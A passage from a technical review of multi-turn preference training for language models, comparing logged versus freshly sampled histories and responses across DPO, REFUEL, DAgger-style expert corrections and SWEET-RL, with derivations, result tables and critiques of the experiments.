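With SFT, the source made a large difference. Training EuroLLM-9B on its own best responses left its score about the same, while training it on aya-3B's best responses lowered its score by almost 7 points. With DPO, the source hardly mattered on average, and training on aya-3B's pairs even gave better results on the Danish tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the origin of the data, not its quality, causes the on-policy advantage. Their experiment can't establish this, because aya-3B is also the weaker model, scoring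 48.4 on the Danish tests against 65.0 for EuroLLM-9B.

The table also doesn't prove that DPO protects old abilities better than SFT, because the learning rate for SFT was forty times higher. Results from Geng and colleagues do suggest that it does, though. SFT on chosen responses written by weaker models lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same preference pairs raised it to 64.5.

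DPO can also cause forgetting. Djuhera and colleagues found that training Llama 3.1 on a code-only dataset lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. A Qwen 2.5 model's score on that test did not fall after training on the same data. When Pan and colleagues ran DPO on Tülu 3 with a small set of prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations, every run weakened the model's ability to follow precise instructions. The loss was about 2 points when they paired the best response with the worst, and nearly 8 when both responses were poor.

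In *RL's Razor*, Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025) argue that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. The EuroLLM results suggest that a single batch of the model's own samples may already help, since the main runs did not collect new samples during training. When Zhang and colleagues tried online DPO, the model's score on the Danish tests stayed within 0.2 points of where it started, while offline DPO raised it by about 0.6. Tang and colleagues found the opposite, but Zhang and colleagues used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64 for the online version and tested it in only one language.

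### What may differ in a conversation

The Olmo 3 data include multi-turn pairs, but the controlled comparisons use almost entirely single-turn data. Pan and colleagues, for example, kept only the first exchange from each Open Assistant conversation before training.

The division between checkable and open-ended tasks is harder to apply to a conversation, because one conversation can include both. The gym customer first wants a letter, whose quality is partly a matter of taste, and later asks whether the gym can charge, which has a correct answer under the contract. If Li and Khashabi's pattern holds in dialogue, the best source of responses could change from one turn to the next.

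The result of Sun and colleagues' check could also vary by turn. A model may write better opening replies than those in the off-policy pool but worse ones after five turns, when it has more details to track. A check that uses only opening prompts would miss this, so a developer would need to repeat it at several points in the conversation.

The Tülu 3 developers trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens, which a long conversation can exceed before the reply being compared begins. A habit of writing long replies does little harm in a test with one answer, but in a conversation each long reply stays in the history and takes up space in every later prompt.

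## When the earlier turns come from another model

A developer can sample both candidate responses from the current policy and still train it only on histories it would never have produced itself.

### A mistake the logs do not contain

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a maths tutor that makes a small error early in a conversation. Suppose a student asks for help with 3(x − 2) = 12. In the logs, a strong tutor expands the left side to 3x − 6, and the student asks how to isolate x. The current model sometimes writes 3x − 2 instead. When it does, the student works out that x is 14/3, sees that the textbook gives 6, and asks what went wrong.

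The model should now admit the mistake and redo the expansion. The logs contain no examples of this, because the strong tutor never made the mistake. Sampling new responses to the logged histories doesn't help, since both candidates follow a correct first step and the judge only compares two explanations of how to isolate x. The model may become very good at those explanations and still handle the confused student badly. If it defends its error, the third turn starts from a history even less like those in the logs.

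The example holds only if the logs come from an expert. Logs from a weaker assistant contain many errors and complaints, as the WildChat conversations do. Another model made those errors, but an older version of the model being trained probably makes many of the same ones.

### How far the histories can drift apart

Wang and colleagues derive a limit on how much this drift can change the outcome of a conversation. Let $\pi$ be the model in training and $\pi'$ the policy that wrote the logs, and number the $H$ turns from 0 to $H-1$. Let $d_t^{\pi}$ be the distribution of histories at turn $t$ when $\pi$ writes the assistant's replies. The derivation uses two distances:

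$$\Delta_t = \lVert d_t^{\pi} - d_t^{\pi'} \rVert_1, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_t^{\pi'}} \lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s) - \pi'(\cdot \mid s) \rVert_1$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible texts. This sum is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. So $\Delta_t$ measures the mismatch in histories, and $\varepsilon_t$, the per-turn deviation, measures how differently the two policies would reply to the same logged history.

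At turn 0 the history is just the user's opening message, so $\Delta_0 = 0$. At any turn, the probability of a history $s$ followed by a reply $y$ is $d_t(s)\,\pi(y \mid s)$. Adding and subtracting $d_t^{\pi'}(s)\,\pi(y \mid s)$ gives

$$\big| d_t^{\pi}\pi - d_t^{\pi'}\pi' \big| \;\le\; \big| d_t^{\pi} - d_t^{\pi'} \big|\,\pi \;+\; d_t^{\pi'}\,\big| \pi - \pi' \big|$$

The first term on the right sums to $\Delta_t$ over all histories and replies, because the probabilities of the replies to any history add up to one. The second sums to $\varepsilon_t$. The mismatch after the assistant's reply is therefore at most $\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t$.

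The user then answers. Users react in the same way to the same history and reply, whichever policy wrote them, so their messages cannot increase the mismatch. This gives

$$\Delta_{t+1} \le \Delta_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad \Delta_t \le \varepsilon_0 + \varepsilon_1 + \dots + \varepsilon_{t-1}$$

Finally, suppose each turn earns a reward between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, and let the return $J$ be the expected total. The expected rewards at turn $t$ differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_t + \varepsilon_t)$. Adding up the turns gives

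$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi')| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} (\varepsilon_0 + \dots + \varepsilon_t) \;=\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

A deviation at turn $i$ counts at that turn and at every later one, or $H-i$ times in total. With a deviation of 0.1 at every turn and $R_{\max} = 1$, the limit is 0.1 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 1.5 for five turns and 5.5 for ten. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the errors of a simulated user.

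### What the bound leaves open

Wang and colleagues conclude that errors from training on logged histories compound quadratically. The theorem allows this but does not show that it happens. It bounds the size of the difference in return but not its sign, so the trained model may have the higher return. If training corrects a mistake at turn 0, the correction counts as a deviation just as a new mistake would.

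The derivation also holds for any two policies, however they were trained, including one that learned entirely from its own conversations. It therefore can't show that training on logs is the cause of any damage that occurs.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. It compares exact texts, and two models that phrase things differently may have almost no long replies in common, even if the replies mean the same thing. The deviation is then close to 2 and the bound for five turns is close to 30, although two returns over five turns can't differ by more than 10 when rewards are between −1 and 1.

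The quadratic growth depends on every turn earning a reward. If only the last turn does, the same derivation gives a limit of $R_{\max}(\varepsilon_0 + \dots + \varepsilon_{H-1})$, which is 0.5 for five turns in the example and 1.0 for ten. Wang and colleagues reward only the final result in their experiments, so the worst case there is linear growth.

In those experiments, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on fixed histories reached 85.0% accuracy in maths conversations, while one trained in live conversations with a simulated user reached 89.3%. But on document editing, live training lowered the score from 33.8 to 26.1, which Wang and colleagues blame on the simulator. The fixed histories came from conversations with a different simulated user, so the user's side of the training conversations differed too.

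### DAgger

The argument comes from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions. Ross and Bagnell showed that if a learner makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the expert encounters, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when acting alone. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from this earlier result.

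Some problems do behave this badly. In one example, the learner predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one, and it is wrong 1% of the time when that previous item is correct. When it relies on its own predictions, one error leads to more. By the formula Ross and colleagues quote, it gets about 29 of 100 items wrong on average, instead of 1.

More demonstrations from the expert may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human player. Extra laps from the human didn't reduce how often the kart fell off the track, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a bad position.

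Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the expert's advice in situations the learner gets itself into:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, a program that had only copied the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. With DAgger, the program got stuck in early rounds and learned from the expert how to get free.

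The benefit was smaller in a handwriting test, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The learner read words one letter at a time, and its own earlier output affected only a small part of its input, the previous letter.

DAgger guarantees that the extra cost grows with $uT\epsilon$ instead of $T^2\epsilon$. The error rate in the learner's own situations is $\epsilon$, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small, but if a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears. The tutor's slip is easy to repair because one honest correction puts the student back on track, whereas no expert can undo an agent's deletion of the only copy of a file.

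In the terms used for preference data, DAgger combines on-policy histories with off-policy responses. Sampling fresh responses to logged conversations does the reverse.

### Letting an expert take over midway

*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adapted DAgger to language model agents that fix software bugs. These agents read files, run tests and edit code over as many as 80 turns. To measure the drift, Lauffer and colleagues ran a student model and its expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 times on each of ten problems. They used an embedding model to convert the history at every turn into a vector, then measured the distance between the student's and the expert's vectors.

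The distance dipped slightly over about the first ten turns, then rose sharply until about turn 30 and more slowly after that. Different samples of the expert's own runs stayed close to each other. The student's history diverged from the expert's even though the student had already learned to imitate this expert. But the measurement covers only ten problems, and a history can differ from the expert's without being worse.

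DAgger asks the expert for a single action at each point in the student's run. Only a finished repair can be tested, so Lauffer and colleagues instead let the student work until a randomly chosen turn, up to the thirtieth, and then had the expert finish the job. They call the results on-policy expert corrections. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) describes the same kind of takeover in AggreVaTe, a method that builds on DAgger.

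In one run, the student searched for the bug for 29 turns without finding it, then the expert took over and found and fixed it. Lauffer and colleagues kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, removed runs with long repetitive loops, and trained the student only on the expert's part. The table shows the share of problems that a 32-billion-parameter student solved after this training on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs.

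| Additional training data | Solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2 |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0 |
| 961 corrections and 961 full expert runs | 39.0 |
| 961 corrections and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0 |
| The same, also training on the student's part | 31.8 |

With corrections in place of some of the expert's runs, the student solved about 15 more problems after training on fewer examples. The gain disappeared when the student also learned to reproduce its own earlier actions (last row). Training only on the student's own successful runs made the 32-billion-parameter model worse. So on-policy histories helped here, but imitating on-policy responses hurt. That harm may not carry over to preference training, which can mark a poor response as rejected.

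If practice at recovery explains the gain, later takeovers should help more, because the histories are further from the expert's. The evidence for this is weak. Training on takeovers in turns 0 to 6 gave a score of 31.0%, compared with 32.4% for turns 7 to 15 and 32.6% for turns 16 to 30. The highest and lowest scores differ by only eight problems. The method also lacks DAgger's guarantee, and the students' histories become less on-policy as training proceeds.

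### Models that get lost in their own conversations

A model benefits most from training on its own histories when it handles them badly. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) found that many models do in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code or solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. All 15 models did worse than when they received the whole instruction at once, with an average drop of 39%. When the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept about 95% of their original performance, so rewording the instructions as pieces explains little of the drop.

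Scores on the models' best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between their best and worst runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then kept relying on it as new information arrived. To separate the effect of missing information from that of the earlier conversation, one test had the user repeat every piece of information in a final message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same information in a list with no conversation before it.

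In these conversations, the model being tested wrote all the assistant's replies, so the histories were on-policy. The results do not directly measure the harm from another model's replies, but they show that a model can handle a history of its own replies badly, which is the weakness in the tutoring example. Laban and colleagues did not test whether different training data would fix this.

The set-up is also artificial. Users seldom split a request into such small pieces, although GPT-4o and its smaller version became unreliable with only two pieces. But every simulated conversation eventually supplied all the information, which real users may not do.

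Newer models have the same problem, some to a lesser degree. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss was 0.193 for GPT-4o, smaller for GPT-5.6 Luna (0.137) and Grok 4.5 (0.164), and larger for DeepSeek V3.2 (0.211) and Qwen3-14B (0.224).

### Taking the earlier replies away

Li and colleagues then tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. In 2,973 finished conversations, they replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the users' messages, and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This gain of 0.027 is about a seventh of the average loss across the five models, which was roughly 0.19.

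The average effect was small, but scores rose sharply on some tasks and fell sharply on others. They rose by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to software tools and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies held code that the model needed. Among tasks with a right or wrong result, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Filler text of the same length as the original replies had almost the same effect as the single word, so a shorter prompt does not explain the result.

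To find which replies mattered, Li and colleagues selected 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version. They replaced one reply at a time and let the model continue from there with the same user messages. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. But they tried about six replacements per conversation, and on average, 57.6% of a conversation's replacements made no difference. Some of the improvements may be luck, since when they repeated 60 of the replacements with the largest effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

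Real conversations depend less on earlier replies than these tasks suggest. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) studied 350 conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, each with five to ten exchanges. They found that 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own. Four models then answered with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 compared the answers.

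The earlier replies in this test came from the original logs, so the models were continuing another model's conversation. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, or keeping only the latest exchange, left quality about the same or better for three of the four models. Removing all the assistant's replies but keeping the user's messages lowered quality modestly. When the models had written the earlier replies themselves, removing them often made little difference.

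Earlier replies can also make later answers worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code using the UMAP method and later asked for t-SNE instead. The model kept a UMAP setting, which introduced a bug. A judge model found carry-over of this kind in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's answers, spread over 39% of the conversations. When Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier replies in 96 of these cases with unrelated text of equal length, the judge no longer found the problem in any of them. Some of the problems would probably have disappeared in any second attempt, but chance is unlikely to explain all 96.

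### Continuing another model's conversation

Earlier turns written by another model do not necessarily make a model's reply worse. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply in a conversation except the last, which a second model wrote. They tried all 72 pairings of nine models on two tests, one with questions about a passage and one with instructions that accumulate over three turns. As a baseline, the second model wrote every reply.

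About a quarter of the pairings (34) differed clearly from the baseline, and 25 of those were improvements. GPT-5-nano, a small model, scored 13 points higher on the instruction test when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored almost 8 points lower when GPT-5-nano had written them. The largest effects appeared on this test, which may be because it partly measures how well the earlier replies set a format to follow.

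The influence of quality is clearer in long tasks. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched coding agents partway through SWE-bench Verified problems. The second model received either the full history or only the edited files. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The two directions of the switch involve different sets of problems, so the scores for a model working alone differ between rows.

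| Switch | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Second model, full history | Second model, files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, weaker to stronger | 60.7 | 79.2 | 69.2 | 72.4 |
| GPT-5.6, weaker to stronger | 58.7 | 83.7 | 67.5 | 79.7 |
| Claude, stronger to weaker | 54.6 | 75.8 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6, stronger to weaker | 63.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 75.4 |

The stronger model did better without the weaker model's earlier turns, while the weaker model did better with the stronger model's. If unfamiliar history were the main problem, removing it should have helped both models. The content of the earlier turns seems to have mattered more than whether the second model would have written them.

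This suggests that a model trained on expert histories may perform well in training, where those histories make the next reply easier, and worse once it has to build on its own earlier turns. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) cites earlier work that found this pattern in agents, where better predictions on expert histories did not always lead to better results in use.

### Ordinary chat and long tasks

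In ordinary chat, the shift in histories is probably small at most turns. Many logged conversations have only one turn, as in Gao and colleagues' data, so their histories contain no assistant replies. In longer chats, many messages stand alone or depend mainly on the latest exchange, and users can correct a mistake as soon as they notice it, which limits the harm from one bad reply. Two models may also word their replies differently enough to make the formal distance between their histories very large without changing what the next reply should be.

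The exceptions are conversations that build one result over several turns, such as a letter, a program or a worked solution. In these, an early guess can shape everything that follows, and logs from a better assistant contain too few examples of correcting a wrong one. The assistant could answer the gym customer's question about charges given almost any history, but a request to change the second paragraph depends on the letter the assistant wrote.

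Long tasks give more reason for concern because each action changes what the agent sees next, some mistakes are hard to undo, and the student's histories moved away from the expert's even after imitation training. An agent's own errors can also lead it to make more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found this in long sequences of simple steps, where models kept going longer if they could see only the most recent turns.

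*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that the effect in those experiments did not depend on model size but disappeared when models reasoned before answering. Reasoning helped less in tests by Laban and colleagues, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models. A reasoning model can recalculate a sum, but it may not notice that it guessed wrong about what the user wanted.

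Most of these experiments changed the history at inference time rather than during training. They show where a model is sensitive to its earlier turns, and so where off-policy histories could hurt performance. The best evidence here that changing the training histories helps comes from the corrections for coding agents, which raised the score by three or four points over expert runs alone. This gain is useful but far smaller than a quadratic bound over 80 turns would allow.

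## Experiments that change the history and the responses separately

Replacing logged conversations with fresh ones usually changes both the history and the compared responses. In the paper that introduced REFUEL, Gao and colleagues changed them one at a time, keeping the starting model, reward model and judge the same. Of the published comparisons in dialogue, theirs comes closest to measuring the effect of each change.

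### How REFUEL learns from two endings

One round of REFUEL has six steps:

1. Take an opening message from the dataset and pick a conversation length from one to five turns at random.
2. Let the current policy hold a conversation of that length with a simulated user.
3. Pick one of its turns at random and go back to the history at that point.
4. Have the policy write a second reply there and carry on with the user to the same length.
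5. Score both complete conversations with a reward model.
6. After doing this for every opening message, train the policy to match the differences in score.

The last step uses much the same algebra as DPO. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy in round $k$, and let $Q(s,y)$ be the expected final score if the assistant gives reply $y$ at history $s$ and $\pi_k$ writes all its later replies. Each round looks for a policy that favours replies with a high $Q$ but stays close to $\pi_k$. The best such policy is

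$$\pi_{k+1}(y \mid s) = \frac{\pi_k(y \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q(s,y)}}{Z(s)}$$

where a larger $\eta$ allows a bigger change. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for one reply from the equation for another at the same history removes $Z(s)$:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y \mid s)}{\pi_k(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_k(y' \mid s)}\right) = Q(s,y) - Q(s,y')$$

Nobody knows $Q$, but the score of a finished conversation is a noisy measurement of it. If $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the two endings, REFUEL minimises

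$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid s)}{\pi_k(y \mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid s)}{\pi_k(y' \mid s)}\right) - (R - R')\right)^2\right]$$

This works because the two endings share a history. Over many endings, $R$ averages $Q(s,y)$ and $R'$ averages $Q(s,y')$, so $R - R'$ is an unbiased estimate of $Q(s,y) - Q(s,y')$. A single pair of endings may be far off, but the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average, so the chance errors cancel with enough data. If the two conversations had different histories, the difference in score would also reflect how promising each history was. A gym customer whose contract ends next week may be easy to satisfy whatever the assistant writes, and the assistant's reply would get credit for a score that came from the history.

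The estimate is unbiased only for the simulated user and the reward model that produced the scores. If real users react differently, simulating more endings won't correct the error.

Using the size of the score difference matters when the final scores vary a lot. Suppose that asking the gym customer about the notice clause leads to a score of 0.9 in 40% of conversations and 0.4 in the rest, an average of 0.6, while shortening the letter immediately always leads to 0.5. Asking is better on average but loses 60% of the paired comparisons, so DPO would train the policy to prefer shortening the letter. REFUEL's average target is 0.1 in favour of asking. With $\eta = 10$, the value used in the second round, the policy's probability of asking relative to shortening should rise to about 2.7 times its previous value.

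Gao and colleagues also prove a guarantee that treats histories and responses separately. Suppose the policy fits the differences in $Q$ with an average squared error of $\epsilon$. Leaving out constants, after $T$ rounds at least one of the policies so far falls short of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by no more than

$$H\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s\, C_y\, \epsilon}$$

where $H$ is the number of turns. $C_s$ is the largest ratio between the probability of a history under $\pi^*$ and its probability under the policy that generated the data, and $C_y$ is the same ratio for single replies. The two coverage terms multiply. If $\pi^*$ is ten times as likely to reach some history and four times as likely to give some reply, the second term is about 6.3 times as large as with perfect coverage. On-policy data do not make these ratios small automatically. If the model never steers a conversation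 to the places where $\pi^*$ would take it, $C_s$ is infinite and the guarantee is empty.

### Changing one part at a time

For the main comparison, Gao and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and took opening messages from UltraInteract, a collection of conversations about reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulated the user. Each trained model held 500 five-turn conversations with this simulated user, and GPT-4 compared them with conversations by the original model. A win rate below 50% therefore means that training made the model worse.

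The experiments used three losses: DPO; REBEL, the single-turn method that REFUEL extends; and RLOO, which raises or lowers a response's probability according to how its reward compares with the other response's. Every model in this table was trained only on the last turn of each conversation. The figures are percentage win rates, averaged over the five turns.

| Training data | DPO | REBEL | RLOO |
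|---|---|---|---|
| Logged history, logged responses | 45.8 | 46.7 | 46.4 |
| Logged history, fresh responses | 51.6 | 51.5 | 44.3 |
| Fresh history, fresh responses | 53.7 | 54.2 | 48.0 |

Fresh histories raised the win rate with all three losses, but fresh responses raised it only with DPO and REBEL. With DPO, fresh responses added 5.9 points and fresh histories a further 2.0. With REBEL, the gains were 4.8 and 2.7. With RLOO, fresh responses lowered the win rate by 2.1 points and fresh histories then raised it by 3.7, but all three RLOO models ended up worse than the untrained model.

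The design lacks a fourth combination, in which the history is fresh but the responses come from another source. A log cannot supply those responses because it contains no replies to new conversations. Another model would have to write them, as the expert does in DAgger. The table therefore shows only what fresh histories add when the responses are also fresh. They might add more or less when the responses come from another source.

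REFUEL differs from the method in the last row because it trains on responses from any turn and judges them by how the conversation ends. Its win rate was 56.3% after one round and 56.6% after two, so regenerating the whole dataset for the second round made almost no difference. The final model's win rates for turns one to five were 55.2%, 53.4%, 58.8%, 57.2% and 58.6%. Most of the other trained models did worse in later turns than in the first.

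Gao and colleagues also trained models on any turn of the logged conversations, with the current policy writing both endings. Together with REFUEL's first round, this gives a second comparison, between models that all use a REBEL-style loss:

| History | Last turn only | Any turn, judged by the ending |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| Fresh | 54.2 | 56.3 |

Fresh histories added 2.7 points in the first column and 2.1 in the second. Training on any turn, rather than only the last, added about as much, and the gain from combining the two changes was nearly the sum of their separate gains. Much of REFUEL's advantage over the usual last-turn methods may therefore come from judging replies by their consequences, which a developer can also do starting from logged conversations.

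### The gain at each turn

A mismatch in histories should do no harm at the first turn, because there are no earlier replies, but it should do more harm at later turns. The next table shows how many points each model gained at each turn when fresh histories replaced logged ones. The responses were fresh in both cases.

| Loss | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
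| DPO | +0.6 | +1.2 | +1.4 | +3.4 | +3.6 |
| REBEL | −4.8 | +0.4 | +2.6 | +6.0 | +9.4 |
| RLOO | −2.2 | +5.8 | +5.0 | +6.2 | +3.6 |

For DPO and REBEL, the gain grows with every turn, as the compounding bound allows. But the models with fresh histories were also trained on about six times as many fifth turns, because the logged conversations were mostly short. They should do better at that turn even if it makes no difference who wrote the earlier replies. The same imbalance could explain REBEL's 4.8-point loss at the first turn, where the history cannot be the cause.

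The mix of conversation lengths also weakens the contrast the experiment was meant to test. More than half of the logged last-turn pairs had no earlier assistant replies, and the share was about 72% for pairs taken from a random turn of each logged conversation. The effect of a history with off-policy replies could be larger than these averages suggest.

### How much could be chance

Gao and colleagues give no error bars, but the size of the test allows a rough estimate. With 500 comparisons, the standard error is about 2.2 points for a win rate near 50% and about 3.2 points for the difference between two such rates. For the difference between two five-turn averages, it would be 1.4 points if the verdicts at the five turns were independent and 3.2 if they always agreed. The actual value is somewhere between, and testing all the models on the same opening messages should reduce it a little.

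On this scale, DPO's 5.9-point gain from fresh responses is probably real, but its 2.0-point gain from fresh histories could easily be chance. The evidence for fresh histories is better when the results are taken together, since they help with all three losses and again in training on any turn, by 2.0 to 3.7 points each time. These four results are not fully independent, because they share test prompts and an opponent. None of these estimates includes the variation between repeated training runs of the same model.

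REFUEL's lead over the untrained model at turn 5 is nearly four standard errors, so its training clearly worked. Its average lead over DPO on fresh histories, 3.0 points, is less certain. The claim that REFUEL's 8-billion-parameter model beats Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in conversations of more than three turns is also less certain, since it led by 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 at turn 5. The larger model was ahead overall, at 61.2%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer release of the same size with no extra training, averaged 55.4%, close to REFUEL's score.

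### What else changed with the data

Switching from logged to fresh responses is partly a change in quality. The reward model picked the chosen response in both cases, so the labels are comparable, but the responses came from different sources. The logged set was also three times as large. Training on it left every model below 50%, even though the starting model had already been through extensive post-training. Fresh responses may have helped because they were on-policy, or because the logged ones were worse than what Llama 3 could already write.

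The training settings also changed. For DPO, $\beta$ was 0.3 with logged responses, 0.03 with fresh responses to logged histories, and 0.1 with fresh histories, so the three models were not equally free to move away from their starting point. For REBEL, $\eta$ was ten times as large with fresh responses as with logged ones. Only RLOO had the same listed settings throughout, and fresh responses did not help it. The comparison of histories is cleaner because the settings for REBEL and RLOO stayed the same between logged and fresh histories, and both losses gave better results with fresh histories.

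A more basic problem is that the same simulated user appeared in training and testing. Models with fresh histories had trained with this user, but models with logged histories had not, except those that played out their own endings. The prompt told the simulator to give a reason and then a question, so it always asked another question and never just thanked the assistant or gave up. The simulator also generated questions separately for each model, so GPT-4 was comparing two conversations that might have gone in different directions, and a good reply could have led to a harder follow-up.

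GPT-4's verdicts are also weak evidence of whether the answers were right. Gao and colleagues present one of REFUEL's conversations as an example of concise replies that build on earlier turns. The user asks for the least number of square tiles that will pave a room measuring 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. The model wrongly converts the second length to 877 cm and answers 933, when the correct answer is 13,431. It then reuses the wrong area in all four of its later replies, and the simulated user never objects. The replies are concise, but the model never corrects its mistake, and learning to do so was supposed to be the main benefit of training on its own histories.

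### Questions written in advance

Gao and colleagues' second setting, in which the users' messages came from existing conversations, removes some of these problems. No model could benefit from prior exposure to the simulator, and every design used the conversation lengths in the datasets. The policy also generated new data after every 32 examples instead of once per round. GPT-4 again compared 500 conversations with those of the untrained model, this time judging each conversation as a whole.

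| Method | Anthropic's dataset | UltraInteract |
|---|---|---|
| REBEL, logged history, last turn | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| REBEL, fresh history, last turn | 80.2 | 73.4 |
| REBEL, logged history, any turn | 78.6 | 34.4 |
| REFUEL | 82.8 | 79.6 |

On Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, fresh histories added 0.6 points with REBEL and 0.5 with RLOO, well within a standard error of about 2.5. On UltraInteract, they added 3.0 points with both losses. The UltraInteract conversations were shorter on average, so length doesn't explain the larger gain. UltraInteract tasks are more likely to build on earlier answers than questions in ordinary chat, which often make sense on their own.

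About 59% of the UltraInteract conversations had a single turn, where the history makes no difference. If the test conversations had the same mix and all of the gain came from the longer ones, the gain in those longer conversations would be about seven points. The same calculation for Anthropic's data gives less than one point. Both are rough estimates from noisy results, but they fit the idea that off-policy histories matter mainly when later turns depend on earlier replies.

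This setting may understate the effect because the user cannot react to the model's mistakes. The model must continue from those mistakes, but it never receives the confused or annoyed messages they would have caused.

REFUEL did best on both datasets. It beat REBEL with fresh histories by 2.6 points on Anthropic's data, about one standard error, and by 6.2 points on UltraInteract, more than two standard errors. Training on any turn of the logged UltraInteract conversations scored 34.4%, which is odd because the same design did well with a simulated user. RLOO collapsed in the same way, to 33.3%. A failure in training is more likely than a history effect large enough to explain the 45-point gap between logged and fresh histories on UltraInteract.

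The reward model ranked the methods differently from GPT-4. On UltraInteract, REBEL with logged histories had the highest reward score (0.93, against 0.87 for REFUEL and 0.82 for REBEL with fresh histories), so choosing by reward alone would have selected a model with a lower win rate. That model's KL divergence from the starting model was also about twice that of REBEL with fresh histories.

### Better judgements at logged histories

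In *SWEET-RL*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the histories fixed and improved the judging instead. They built ColBench, in which an assistant works with a simulated user to produce a program or a web page. In the programming task, the user first gives a vague description of a Python function, but knows the details because it can see the reference code. The assistant has up to ten rounds to ask questions and submit a function, which must pass ten hidden tests.

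The training data came from 15,000 conversations between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 70-billion-parameter model simulating the user. One baseline, multi-turn DPO, pairs a more successful conversation with a less successful one about the same task. SWEET-RL uses such pairs to train a critic that scores single turns. The critic has access to the reference code, but the assistant does not. The assistant then writes 16 new replies to each logged history, the critic ranks them, and DPO trains the assistant to prefer a reply from the better half to one from the worse half. SWEET-RL therefore combines logged histories with new responses, while multi-turn DPO takes both histories and responses from the log.

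The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test tasks on which the function passed all its tests. The second column is for a larger model trained on the 8-billion-parameter model's conversations.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 35.0 |
| Imitating successful conversations | 28.2 | 31.9 |
| Multi-turn DPO | 34.4 | 41.8 |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4 | 45.6 |

SWEET-RL's lead over multi-turn DPO depends on its critic seeing the reference code, and isn't mainly due to the fresh responses. When Zhou and colleagues hid the code from the critic, the assistant still trained on fresh responses, but its success rate fell to 31.2%, slightly below that of multi-turn DPO. Fresh responses helped only when the critic could rank them well. A critic that sees the reference code can tell that a dull question about duplicate items in a list will matter at the end, which is hard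 to see from the conversation alone.

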